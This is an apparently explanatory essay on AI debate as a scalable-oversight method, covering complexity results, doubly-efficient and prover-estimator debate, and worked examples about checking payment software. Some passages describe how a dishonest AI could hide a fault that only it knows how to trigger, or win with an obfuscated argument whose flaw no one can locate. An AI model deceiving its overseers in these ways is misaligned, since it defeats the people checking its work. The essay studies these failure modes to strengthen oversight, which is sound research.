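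Gilboa and colleagues also consider a robust winner, an output that must beat every rival under each of an exponentially large collection of comparison rules, or judges. In their classification, deciding whether a robust winner exists is no harder than it is for a single rule, although with more judges it is less likely that any output qualifies.

### One challenge instead of a search

The engineer could leave the search to a second AI system. The first system names an output, the second names the rival most likely to beat it, and the judge compares the two, which makes this a debate with one challenge. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with their holiday debate. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, the first side can be sure of winning only by naming the best one, since otherwise the other side can name a better one. They write the outcome as "there is an $x$ such that,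 for all $y$, the judge approves", which has the same form as the question of whether a winner exists. Longer debates can express harder questions, up to those in the complexity class PSPACE.

If the challenger searches perfectly, it will find a rival that beats W if one exists. So if the rival it names loses to W, every possible rival would lose to W. When the judge's answers vary, a perfect challenger names the rival that W is least likely to beat, and that rival determines W's margin. The engineer then needs to test only one match. For a lead of 0.10 and a 5 percent chance of error, the earlier formula gives 600 judgements, however many outputs are possible.

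A failed challenge is much weaker evidence when the challenger's search is imperfect. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some rival beats W. If the challenger would find such a rival 90 percent of the time when one exists, its failure lowers that chance to about 9 percent. If it would find one only half the time, its failure lowers the chance to about 33 percent. A successful challenge refutes the claim about W even if the challenger found the rival by luck.

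The engineer could estimate the challenger's success rate by giving it outputs for which a better rival is already known. But someone has already found the rival in those cases, so they may be easier than the ones that matter. Repeating the challenge may not add much either. A challenger that tries only small changes would fail every time against the version of the software with everything on, even though the version with everything off is better.

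Perfect search creates a problem if the judge has blind spots. If the judge wrongly prefers some faulty versions to every sound one, as in the earlier example, a perfect challenger would always find one of them. No sound version could pass, so the first system would do best to name a faulty version itself. The more thorough the search, the more the outcome depends on the judge being right about unusual outputs.

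### Finding a lottery with a perfect challenger

A perfect challenger makes W easy to check, but it may not lead the engineer quickly to an output that no rival beats. Suppose the engineer adopts each successful rival as the new W and asks for another challenge. If the outputs form a cycle, this can go on forever. Even if they form a perfect ranking, the challenger might always name the output one place higher, and there could be $2^n$ places to climb.

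If there is no winner, the engineer might settle for a maximal lottery, but it might have to mix so many outputs that nobody could write it down. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that a much shorter one is nearly as good. Draw $k$ outputs from the maximal lottery and then pick one of the $k$ with equal probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given rival beats the short lottery with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. With $N$ possible rivals, the expected number that do so is less than one if

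$$k > \frac{\ln N}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

At least one set of $k$ draws therefore has no such failure. For outputs of 1,000 bits and $\varepsilon = 0.10$, a lottery over about 35,000 outputs is enough to keep any rival from winning more than 60 percent of the time. The proof shows that this short lottery exists but not how to find it, because the proof starts by drawing from another lottery, which nobody has.

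Some work on finding these lotteries treats the challenger as a best-response oracle, which takes any mixture of outputs and instantly returns the output that does best against it. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) shows that, in a zero-sum game where each player has $N$ options, such an oracle reduces the time needed to find an approximate equilibrium from about $N$ steps to about $\sqrt{N}$. It also proves that no method using the oracle can do better in general, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) gives a similar lower bound for estimating the value of such a game. For 100-bit outputs, $\sqrt{N}$ is about $10^{15}$, and for 1,000-bit outputs, about $10^{150}$.

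*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, gives a randomised method that finds nearly optimal mixtures in polynomial time with the help of a perfect solver for NP problems. This seems more hopeful than Hazan and Koren's result, but the game comes as a short program for computing the payoffs, and the solver can answer questions about that program. Hazan and Koren's players see only the oracles' answers. A human judge is closer to Hazan and Koren's case, because there is no program to inspect. An AI judge does run as a program, but a very large one, and no perfect solver exists. Even with a program, accepting an approximate answer makes the problem much easier, since Fortnow and colleagues show that computing the exact value of such a game is as hard as any problem that can be solved in exponential time.

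Methods can also succeed by assuming more about the game or the oracle. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) uses best-response oracles to approximate equilibria even when the players have infinitely many options. It notes that an equilibrium may not exist if a certain measure of the game's complexity is infinite.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, change the oracle instead, with debate in mind. Their "smooth" oracle adds a random amount to every possible answer's score, then returns the answer with the highest total. The noise stops a player from reacting too sharply to the opponent's last move. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by giving the single best answer in every round. With a smooth oracle, regret over $T$ rounds grows like $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, and if both players keep their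 average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium. For 1,000-bit answers, reducing average regret to 0.05 per round takes roughly 280,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor, which is far fewer than $10^{150}$. The method assumes that some system can search all $N$ answers, with their added noise, in a single step.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps in real debates. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading questions, and only the debaters could see the passage. They added random errors to the judge's scores before showing them to the debaters, made the debaters choose their words more randomly, or did both. With both, the judge gave significantly more correct verdicts than with no noise ($p = 0.045$, one-sided test). This is weak evidence, since it was the best of three noisy set-ups and barely passed the usual significance threshold.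 Choosing words more randomly also only loosely imitates an oracle that searches every possible answer.

### Sampling 300 rivals

Statistics offers a cheaper certificate for a weaker claim. Suppose the AI system writes 300 new versions of the payment software, each independently and from the same instructions, and an error-free judge finds that W beats all of them. Let $p$ be the probability that a new version written this way would beat W. The chance of seeing no such version among the 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. If $p$ is 1 percent, this is

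$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

An output that loses to more than 1 percent of new versions would therefore pass this test less than 5 percent of the time. The engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of new versions beat W. In general, ruling out a share $\varepsilon$ with error $\delta$ takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ rivals, so lowering the limit from 1 percent to 0.1 percent at the same confidence takes about 3,000 rivals. The number of rivals needed doesn't depend on how many outputs are possible.

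This only works if the judge is reliable. If the judge wrongly prefers the rival in 5 percent of comparisons, W would win all 300 only about twice in ten million attempts, even if W were better every time. The test could allow for these errors by letting W lose some matches, but with one noisy judgement per rival, it would then estimate W's Borda score, its average win rate against the distribution. That average can be high even if a few rivals consistently beat W.

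As with listed candidates, the evidence has to be fresh, so the engineer must choose W before seeing the 300 rivals. For the same 300 comparisons to be valid whichever of $N$ possible outputs the engineer then chooses, the number of rivals has to rise to about

$$\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 70,000 for 1,000-bit outputs. This still grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Hazan and Koren draw a similar contrast between learning from a fixed distribution, where an optimisation oracle reduces the work to about $\log N$ steps, and playing against an opponent, where it still takes about $\sqrt{N}$.

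This certificate doesn't cover a rival that someone finds by searching. Suppose one new version in a million would beat W. The chance that 300 samples include such a version is 0.03 percent, so W would almost certainly pass. But a system that writes ten million versions and keeps the one that does best against W would almost certainly find a rival that wins. A challenger that can work out where W is weak might find one on its first attempt. The certificate also doesn't cover a different model, or the same model with different instructions, because either changes the distribution of rivals.

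The 300 comparisons are still useful if the company's alternative to W is to ask the same system for another version, because the chance that the judge would prefer the new version is at most about 1 percent. They are much less informative about whether W can withstand a determined critic.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The hardness results are about the worst case. Unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong, no fast method gives the right answer for every comparison rule, but the engineer's own case may still be easy. Computers routinely solve large logical formulas from real engineering problems, although no known method is fast for all formulas. Irving and colleagues likewise describe their complexity results as analogies only.

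An enormous set of rivals can be manageable if the outputs have parts that can be judged separately. Suppose the payment software has 20 parts, and the AI system has written eight versions of each. There are about $10^{18}$ combinations. If the judge scores each part separately and adds up the scores, W beats every other combination exactly when each of its parts beats the seven alternatives, which takes 140 comparisons to check. But the parts of real software often affect one another. A rounding function that is right on its own may be wrong with the library version on the company's servers.

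Small details can also decide whether a problem is easy. Boehmer and Dierking studied how hard it is to check whether another assignment of interns would gain a board member's approval without losing anyone else's. A computer can do this quickly if members approve assignments missing at most one of their preferred pairs, but the problem is coNP-complete if they tolerate two missing pairs. In another variant, the company considers only assignments to which it can't add another pair. For any fixed number of tolerated missing pairs, this effectively leaves a polynomial number of candidates, so a computer can check for a Condorcet winner in polynomial time.

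An engineer also can't assume that W is a typical case if the system that wrote it has a reason to hide something. Suppose W mishandles a payment only when a one-way function turns its reference number into one particular value. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptography depends on it being hard to reverse for typical inputs as well as the worst ones. Suppose also that the judge will prefer a rival to W only if the challenger can show a payment that W gets wrong. The system that wrote W could have picked a reference number and computed the value from it, so it would know which payment W gets wrong. A challenger that doesn't know the number would have to reverse the function to find it.

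## How can debate let a judge check work beyond the judge's own ability?

If a fault in W is well hidden, a challenger may never find a payment that W gets wrong. The engineer can instead ask the system that wrote W to argue, in small steps, that W handles every payment correctly. If W has a fault, at least one step of the argument must be false, and the challenger only has to find a false step. The engineer can then check that step without reading the rest of the argument.

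A judge who only compares two outputs has to notice what makes one better without help, whereas in a debate each side has a reason to point to the step that decides the verdict. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a strong program's move is good, but if two copies of the program play out the rest of the game, the beginner can count the score at the end. The full case for the move is the tree of all possible continuations, and the beginner sees only one path through it.

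One path is good evidence only if both sides play well and neither changes the subject. In the holiday debate, the side proposing Alaska might switch to Hawaii after the other side proposes Bali. It would then lose under Irving and colleagues' rules, even if Hawaii were the best of the three, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

### Halving a dispute

Suppose the payment software adds up 1,024 payments, one per step. One AI system, the proponent, claims a final total, and the challenger gets a different one. The judge doesn't have time to do 1,024 additions. The proponent made a mistake at payment 700 and carried the wrong total forward from there.

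The judge asks the proponent for its total after payment 512. If the challenger agrees with that figure, the mistake must come later; otherwise it must come earlier. The judge then asks for the total at the middle of the remaining half, and so on.

| Round | Proponent gives its total after payment | Is it right? | Payments still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
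| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

After ten halvings, only payment 700, for 31.25, is left. The proponent has given a total of 18,204.50 before it and 18,235.57 after it. The judge does one addition, gets 18,235.75, and decides for the challenger.

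A dishonest proponent would still be caught if it made up its totals as it went. The stretch in dispute always begins with a correct total and ends with a false one. Whatever middle total the proponent gives, one of the two halves does too, and the challenger picks that half. If the proponent is honest, all its totals are right, so the last step will pass whichever halves a dishonest challenger picks.

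The judge's work grows very slowly with the number of steps, since a million steps need only 20 halvings. The debaters save no work, because the challenger has to do the whole sum to know the right total at every midpoint. The judge also has to be able to read what the proponent gives at each midpoint, which is easy for a running total but not for the memory of a program that stores gigabytes of data.

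Irving and colleagues use the same idea to count the primes below $2^n$. The proponent gives a count for the whole range and one for each half, the judge checks that the halves add up, and the challenger picks a half with a wrong count. There are 31 primes below 128, so a proponent that claims 32 must overstate the count for at least one half at every split. After seven splits it has to claim that a single number such as 91 is prime, and the judge can divide 91 by 7. Counting the primes below $2^{100}$ this way would take 100 splits, while the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{50}$ (roughly $10^{15}$) steps.

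### What unlimited debaters could settle

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. It contains P, NP, coNP and every level of the polynomial hierarchy. These computations can be extremely long, since a program with 100 bits of memory can pass through $2^{100}$ states before it repeats one. But 100 halvings are enough to narrow a dispute about such a computation to a single step.

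Irving and colleagues proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, optimal debate before a suitable polynomial-time judge gives the right answer in a polynomial number of statements. A judge working alone can settle problems in P. If one AI system supplies an answer to check, the judge can settle problems in NP, and if an opponent replies once, the judge can settle problems in $\Sigma_2^P$. Each further statement adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE.

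The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In a dispute over $2^{100}$ steps, the honest side has to know the state after $2^{99}$ steps, which is far more than any computer could carry out. If neither side can work out that state, nothing guarantees that the verdict is correct.

The other assumption is optimal play, meaning that each side always makes the statement most likely to win. Irving and colleagues hope that training AI systems against each other will come close to this. Their case for debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that experiments are needed to test whether this holds in a given setting.

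### Making the honest side's work feasible

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed the need for the honest debater to have unlimited computing power. Their honest debater has to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent who does have it. The judge has to be faster still, which is why they call the debate "doubly efficient".

The two sides dispute the result of a set of instructions that they and the judge all know. The proponent claims that following the instructions on a given input leads to the answer "yes", and the challenger denies it. Some steps are ordinary computation, but others need a human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, meaning something that answers questions without showing how it reaches its answers.

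In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. The proponent writes out a transcript with the result of every step, and the challenger names one step that it says is wrong. The judge then checks whether that step follows from the earlier results it depends on. For a computation of $T$ steps, each debater needs about $T \log T$ time, and the judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large $T$ is. Naming one of 1,024 steps takes ten bits, so the challenger's single message replaces the ten halvings.

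This version uses cross-examination, which lets the judge read only selected parts of the transcript and lets the judge and debaters question separate copies of either AI system. A copy hasn't seen the debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit what the original has said since. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues trace the idea to a conversation with Chelsea Voss. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers may need exponentially long proofs. Doubly-efficient debate can use halving instead of cross-examination, but the judge's time then grows with the memory the computation uses.

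#### When human judgement varies

People can answer the same question differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their second version with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. The proponent follows these instructions and, at each step that needs human judgement, states how likely a person is to give a certain answer.

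Suppose it says there is a ¾ probability that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. Each side then picks a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep the fractional part. The study counts as flawed if the result is at most ¾. Neither side can bias the result as long as the other's number is random.

The challenger can dispute the ¾ by stopping the debate. People then judge that one study many times, and the proponent wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to ¾. If the challenger never stops the debate, the judge accepts the proponent's answer.

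This works only if small errors in the stated probabilities can't add up to a large error in the final answer. Suppose the instructions are to answer 1,000 questions and return "yes" only if every answer is "yes". If the true probability of each "yes" is 1 and the proponent states 0.999, the chance of a final "yes" falls from 100 to 37 percent, though no single error is large enough to notice. If the final answer were the majority answer instead, the same errors would make practically no difference.

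Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number $K$. Replacing the oracle $O$ by any other oracle $O'$ must change the probability of a final "yes" by less than $K$ times the largest change in any single answer's probability:

$$\big|P(M^{O} = \text{yes}) - P(M^{O'} = \text{yes})\big| < K \cdot \max_z \big|P(O(z) = \text{yes}) - P(O'(z) = \text{yes})\big|,$$

where $M^O$ is the result of following the instructions with oracle $O$, and $z$ is any question. The instructions must also lead to the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. Under these conditions, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and the judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to $K^2$.

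This number doesn't grow with the length of the work, but it can be large. In the published protocol with $K = 1$, the judge must collect about 20 million judgements to detect errors of about 1/600 in a stated probability, though only if the challenger stops the debate at a step that depends on human judgement. The constants probably serve to keep the proof simple, and a careful design could do much better. The honest side's 60 percent chance of winning is also too low for a certificate. By the Hoeffding calculation used earlier, reducing the chance of a wrong verdict to 5 percent would take a majority vote over about 150 independent debates. The saving disappears if $K$ is as large as $\sqrt{T}$, because the number of judgements is then proportional to the number of steps.

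#### What the honest side has to know

The honest side has to carry out the instructions and predict human judgement accurately at each step. During training, the debaters use what they have learned about people's judgements, so the developers need only the human judgements that the judge collects. Once the system is in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would drop the human judge and accept the proponent's output unless the challenger objects. The engineer would then be relying on training to have produced a challenger that objects when it should.

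The results cover only work that a person could have checked by reading the whole transcript. Reading it could take a lifetime, but each step has to make sense to the person who judges it. Debate in this model therefore helps with the judge's limited time much more than with the judge's limited understanding. The theorem doesn't apply if an AI system reached its answer by a method that has no human-readable transcript of manageable length.

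It also doesn't protect against a judge who is consistently wrong about the disputed step. Even if an honest challenger pointed to the line where W relies on the library's rounding, a judge who trusts the outdated documentation would still decide for W. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

### Counting what the judge reads

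In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how little a judge can read and still decide correctly. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, counting both the input and the debaters' statements. The judge can choose each bit based on those already read.

Suppose a circuit of 1,024 gates computes the answer, where each gate combines two bits into one. The proponent writes down the output of every gate. The challenger points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final gate if its output contradicts the proponent's claim. The judge reads ten bits to learn which gate the challenger chose, then three more for that gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit of $s$ gates, the total is at most

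$$\log_2 s + 3.$$

For circuits that are large but shallow, another method can require less work from the judge. The two sides take turns tracing the dispute back from the final gate, one gate at a time, until they reach a bit of the input. The judge reads only the path and that bit, so the judge's work depends on the circuit's depth instead of its size.

The matching lower limit is about $\log_2 n$ bits when the answer can depend on every one of $n$ input bits. The judge must then be able to reach all $n$ positions, and a judge who reads $\ell$ bits can reach at most about $2^\ell$ positions across all possible values of those bits. For an input of a million bits, the limit is about 20. Letting the judge choose positions at random and be wrong up to a third of the time would lower it by at most three bits.

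The main theorem covers much harder problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can decide using a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. So few bits are enough because the debaters can do most of the judge's work. In an ordinary debate, the judge would need polynomial time to reach a verdict, and this procedure can be written as a circuit. After the debate, the proponent states the output of every gate in the circuit, and the challenger points to a mistake. The judge then checks only that gate instead of working out the verdict.

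Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. The number can be higher, because 20 is close to the lower limit and the theorem allows any fixed multiple of $\log n$. If the judge's procedure takes $n^3$ gates, for example, the formula gives 63 bits, which is still tiny. But the proponent has to write down $10^{18}$ bits, which debate query complexity doesn't count, and the model puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

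The measure also doesn't count the time a human spends. The answer to "Is this clause fair to the customer?" is one bit, but a lawyer may need a day to produce it. To decide whether one line of the payment software is right, a person usually needs to read the lines around it and understand what the program is for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effort of consulting human values as an open problem, along with what happens when the debaters have limited computing power or can't see how the judge works.

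### Proofs without an opponent

Debate needs two evenly matched AI systems, one of which must argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask when a judge could manage with just one system that may not be honest.

Cryptographers have long studied this problem under the name of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's questions, many of them chosen at random. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a single prover, with no opponent, can do this for any true claim in PSPACE, the same range of problems that optimal debate covers. A false claim would almost always fail.

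Shamir's result is hard to apply to work that depends on human judgement, because its technique turns the computation into polynomials and evaluates them at points that don't correspond to any ordinary input. An engineer can say whether an error message is clear, but it makes no sense to ask how clear a point between two messages would be. The PSPACE result for debate relativises, meaning that it still holds when the computation can consult an oracle (here, human judgement), but Shamir's result does not.

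Suppose the instructions ask people 1,024 questions and return "yes" if the number of "yes" answers is even. A dishonest prover can reverse the result by misreporting a single answer. A judge who repeats 100 randomly chosen questions has a 90 percent chance of missing the false answer, but in a debate the challenger would name it. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan (2025) that no efficient single-prover method can work for every computation with an oracle.

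#### When some wrong answers don't matter

Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough in two special cases. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong.

The prover carries out the computation and sends the judge a short fingerprint of the full list of questions and answers, which makes it practically impossible to change the list afterwards. The prover then uses a standard cryptographic method to convince the judge that the instructions, applied to this list, lead to "yes". Finally, the judge picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random and asks people those questions directly.

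If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers are wrong, the result is right anyway. If more are wrong, the chance that the spot check misses all of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} \le e^{-2} \approx 0.135.$$

If a computation can tolerate 5 percent wrong answers, the judge checks 40 entries. Running the procedure three times takes 120 checks and lowers the chance of missing a list with too many errors to about 0.2 percent. These numbers are the same whether there are a thousand questions or a million.

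The fingerprint is secure only against a prover with limited computing power, but Chen and colleagues also give a version that works against provers with unlimited power. That version needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a false answer early on can change which questions come next. The judge's computing time also grows with the total number of questions, though the number of human judgements doesn't.

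Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps with honest mistakes but doesn't make every task robust against a dishonest prover. For example, a contract of 1,000 clauses might be acceptable only if every clause is. If five people judge each clause, there are 5,000 answers, and the prover can hide a bad clause by misreporting three of them. The computation is therefore robust only to errors in fewer than 0.06 percent of the answers, and the judge would have to make more than 3,300 checks, compared with 1,000 for asking one person about each clause directly.

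Software has the same problem, since one bad line can make a version unusable. A survey is a better fit. If 80 percent of customers prefer the new checkout page, a few misreported answers won't change the majority result.

#### When the oracle has algebraic structure

In the second case, the oracle's answers come from a polynomial of low degree, and the computation doesn't have to be robust. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If the prover has committed to a false polynomial, checking it at a random point from a very large range will almost certainly reveal the error. The judge therefore needs only one query to the oracle.

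Suppose the computation makes a million queries, the oracle has degree 1,000, and the range has $2^{128}$ points. The polynomials being compared then have degree at most $10^9$, so the chance that a random point fails to reveal a difference is at most about $3 \times 10^{-30}$.

Any database can be converted into such a polynomial, but the oracle has to supply values at points that don't correspond to any entry. A computer can calculate these values for a database, but a human judge can't, for the same reason that Shamir's method fails. Chen and colleagues call the result a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. They haven't tested either method in practice.

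Both methods also require the judge to have a description of the computation. The judge knows what the prover should do and only lacks the time to do it. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where nobody can write such a description, as when an engineer wouldn't know how to build the payment software.

### From a yes-or-no claim to a better output

These theorems all concern yes-or-no claims about a known procedure. "W is better than Z" becomes such a claim only when someone supplies instructions for comparing two versions. The engineer might decide to run both versions on an agreed set of payments, reject any version that gets one wrong, and then prefer the one that reviewers find easier to read. Debate can establish whether these instructions, followed correctly, favour W, but not whether they are the right instructions.

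The debaters can help by replacing a vague preference with claims that are easier to check. The holiday debate moved from "Bali is better" to whether a passport would arrive in time. Similarly, "W is safer than Z" might become "Z retries a failed payment without checking whether the first attempt went through", which the debaters might then narrow to a dispute about one line of Z. This stops working when both sides' claims are true. If W is faster and Z is easier to read, the judge can't choose between them by checking more facts.

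A debate between two versions also always produces a winner, even if neither version works. The engineer can avoid this by first holding a separate debate for each version on whether it meets the requirements. Comparing them is pointless if both fail, and may be unnecessary if only one passes.

The outputs may be too long for the judge to read, so Irving and colleagues propose that each side commit to its full output at the start and reveal small parts of it during the debate. The judge must be able to trust that a revealed part belongs to the output, because a debate about an undisclosed line of code would be useless. A fingerprint like the one in the single-prover method could guarantee this.

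Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend doubly-efficient debate to the case where the proponent produces the output. The proponent supplies an output W and an argument that W meets the requirements, and the challenger looks for a false step. The theorem requires the honest side to work in polynomial time once it has W and the argument, not counting the work of finding them. Even a W that meets the requirements couldn't pass without a supporting argument of manageable length.

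In principle, yes-or-no debates can also build an output one bit at a time, by asking whether any acceptable version starts with 0, then whether any starts with 00, and so on. Debating one complete proposal is far simpler, because a 1,000-bit output built this way would take 1,000 debates, and one wrong verdict could spoil the rest of the output.

Debate still requires many human judgements when the judge only slightly prefers one output. Suppose the instructions simply ask a human judge whether W is better than Z, and the judge says "yes" with probability 0.52. The theorem for varying judgements doesn't cover this case, because it requires the probability of a final "yes" to be above two-thirds or below one-third. The engineer could instead write instructions that collect many judgements and go with the majority. But for these instructions to return a reliable "yes" at 0.52 and a reliable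 "no" at 0.48, a change of 0.04 in the judge's probability has to change the final probability by more than one-third, so $K$ must be above 8. In general, distinguishing $0.5 + g$ from $0.5 - g$ requires $K$ above $1/(6g)$. The number of judgements is proportional to $K^2$, so it grows with $1/g^2$, just as it did without debate.

The honest side's task is even harder when the claim is that W beats every possible rival, because the challenger must first find a rival Z that W doesn't beat. The PSPACE result assumes computationally unlimited debaters and optimal play, so it covers both the search for Z and the debate that follows. Doubly-efficient debate covers only the debate, because it doesn't guarantee that an honest challenger can find Z in polynomial time.

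## When can the wrong side win a debate?

Halving the dispute over 1,024 payments worked because the challenger knew the right total at every midpoint. Suppose instead that the proponent defends W with 100 claims, each about one kind of payment, and that W works only if all 100 are true. Both AI systems have seen thousands of similar programs and recognise that something is wrong with W. One claim is false, but neither system knows which. If the challenger picks one claim at random for the judge to check, it has a 1 percent chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the judge finds nothing wrong, and the wrong side wins. The judge would have to check 95 of the claims to have a 95 percent chance of finding the false one.

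The wrong side can win a debate with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either debater to locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe encountering this problem while testing debates between people about physics questions. They had already changed the rules to stop evasive answers and shifting definitions, but they could still construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

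### Hiding a flaw without knowing where it is

A dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, the debater picks a statement that has about an even chance of being true, such as "the refund code is sound". The proponent then defends W with two claims:

- The refund code is sound.
- If the refund code is sound, then all of W is sound.

Because W is faulty, exactly one of these claims is false. If the refund code is sound, the fault lies elsewhere and the "if" claim is false. Otherwise, the claim that the refund code is sound is false. Splitting both claims in the same way gives four claims, one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each with less than a 1 percent chance of being false.

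The judge can't just reject long arguments of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of some honest arguments about physics and already had around 30 claims in each. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If W were sound, a dishonest challenger could also say that W had a flaw it couldn't locate. Every claim the judge checked would then be true, compared with 99 in 100 when W is faulty.

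An example from cryptography is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A debater who claims that it is prime can say that it has no prime factor below some chosen number and none above it. A challenger who could always tell which range contained a factor could find one by halving the range about a thousand times, and so break the code. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They saw no similar clue that would expose the physics arguments.

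Obfuscated arguments do not contradict the PSPACE result. That result assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw in such an argument. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for the limited debaters that training can produce.

### Why the debaters can't just write everything out

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation because the proponent writes out every step for the challenger to check. However, the human-readable argument may be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning. Suppose the system needs 1,000 steps, each of which would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million steps. If the proponent writes out the system's 1,000 steps and explains only the one the challenger disputes, it needs just 2,000 steps in total, but the challenger has to know which step to dispute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*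 (2024) explains that this makes obfuscation possible again.

The same post suggests letting the challenger test whether the proponent can answer the questions it claims to have answered. In the factoring example, the challenger multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the proponent where the factors are. The challenger knows the answer, so it can tell if the copy lies. But the copy could truthfully say it doesn't know, and nobody has shown how to prove that the new question is as hard as the original. For some problems, the challenger can't make a suitable question. For example, if the task is to find an input that makes a cryptographic function produce one particular output, creating a solved example is as hard as solving the problem.

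### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer ask the opponent to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
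2. The prover splits the claim into parts, and says whether the estimator's probability for the whole claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false parts.
4. A trusted random draw from those probabilities marks each part true or false. An agreed rule then determines whether the whole claim would be true.
5. The prover scores points if this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
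6. The prover chooses one part. That part becomes the new claim, with the probability that the estimator has just given it, and the debate returns to step 2.

When the claim is simple enough, the judge decides it, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw. With $k$ rounds left after the current one, the prover's score for a round is

$$\rho^{-k}\, s\,(z - \hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability for the claim, and $z$ is 1 if the draw or the judge makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The prover sets $s$ to 1 if it thinks $\hat p$ is too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The number $\rho$ is at least 1, so later rounds count for more. If the parts go through $d$ rounds of splitting, the prover also gets an opening score of $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ when a draw from the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer. The estimator's score is always the negative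 of the prover's.

Consider the 100 claims about the faulty W, with one round of splitting. The estimator knows that W is faulty, so it starts at zero, and the prover gets no opening score. The estimator then says that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Under these probabilities the whole claim is always false, which agrees with its first answer, so the prover gains nothing. The prover picks a part, to which the estimator has given a probability of 0.99, and says that this is too low. In 99 cases out of 100 the judge finds the part true and the prover gains 0.01, and in the remaining case it loses 0.99. The average is

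$$0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.$$

The estimator thus breaks even without knowing where the flaw is.

### When an honest prover can win

But a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities when W is sound. Every part is then true, and the honest prover gains only 0.01. How a true claim depends on its parts determines whether such doubts can defeat it.

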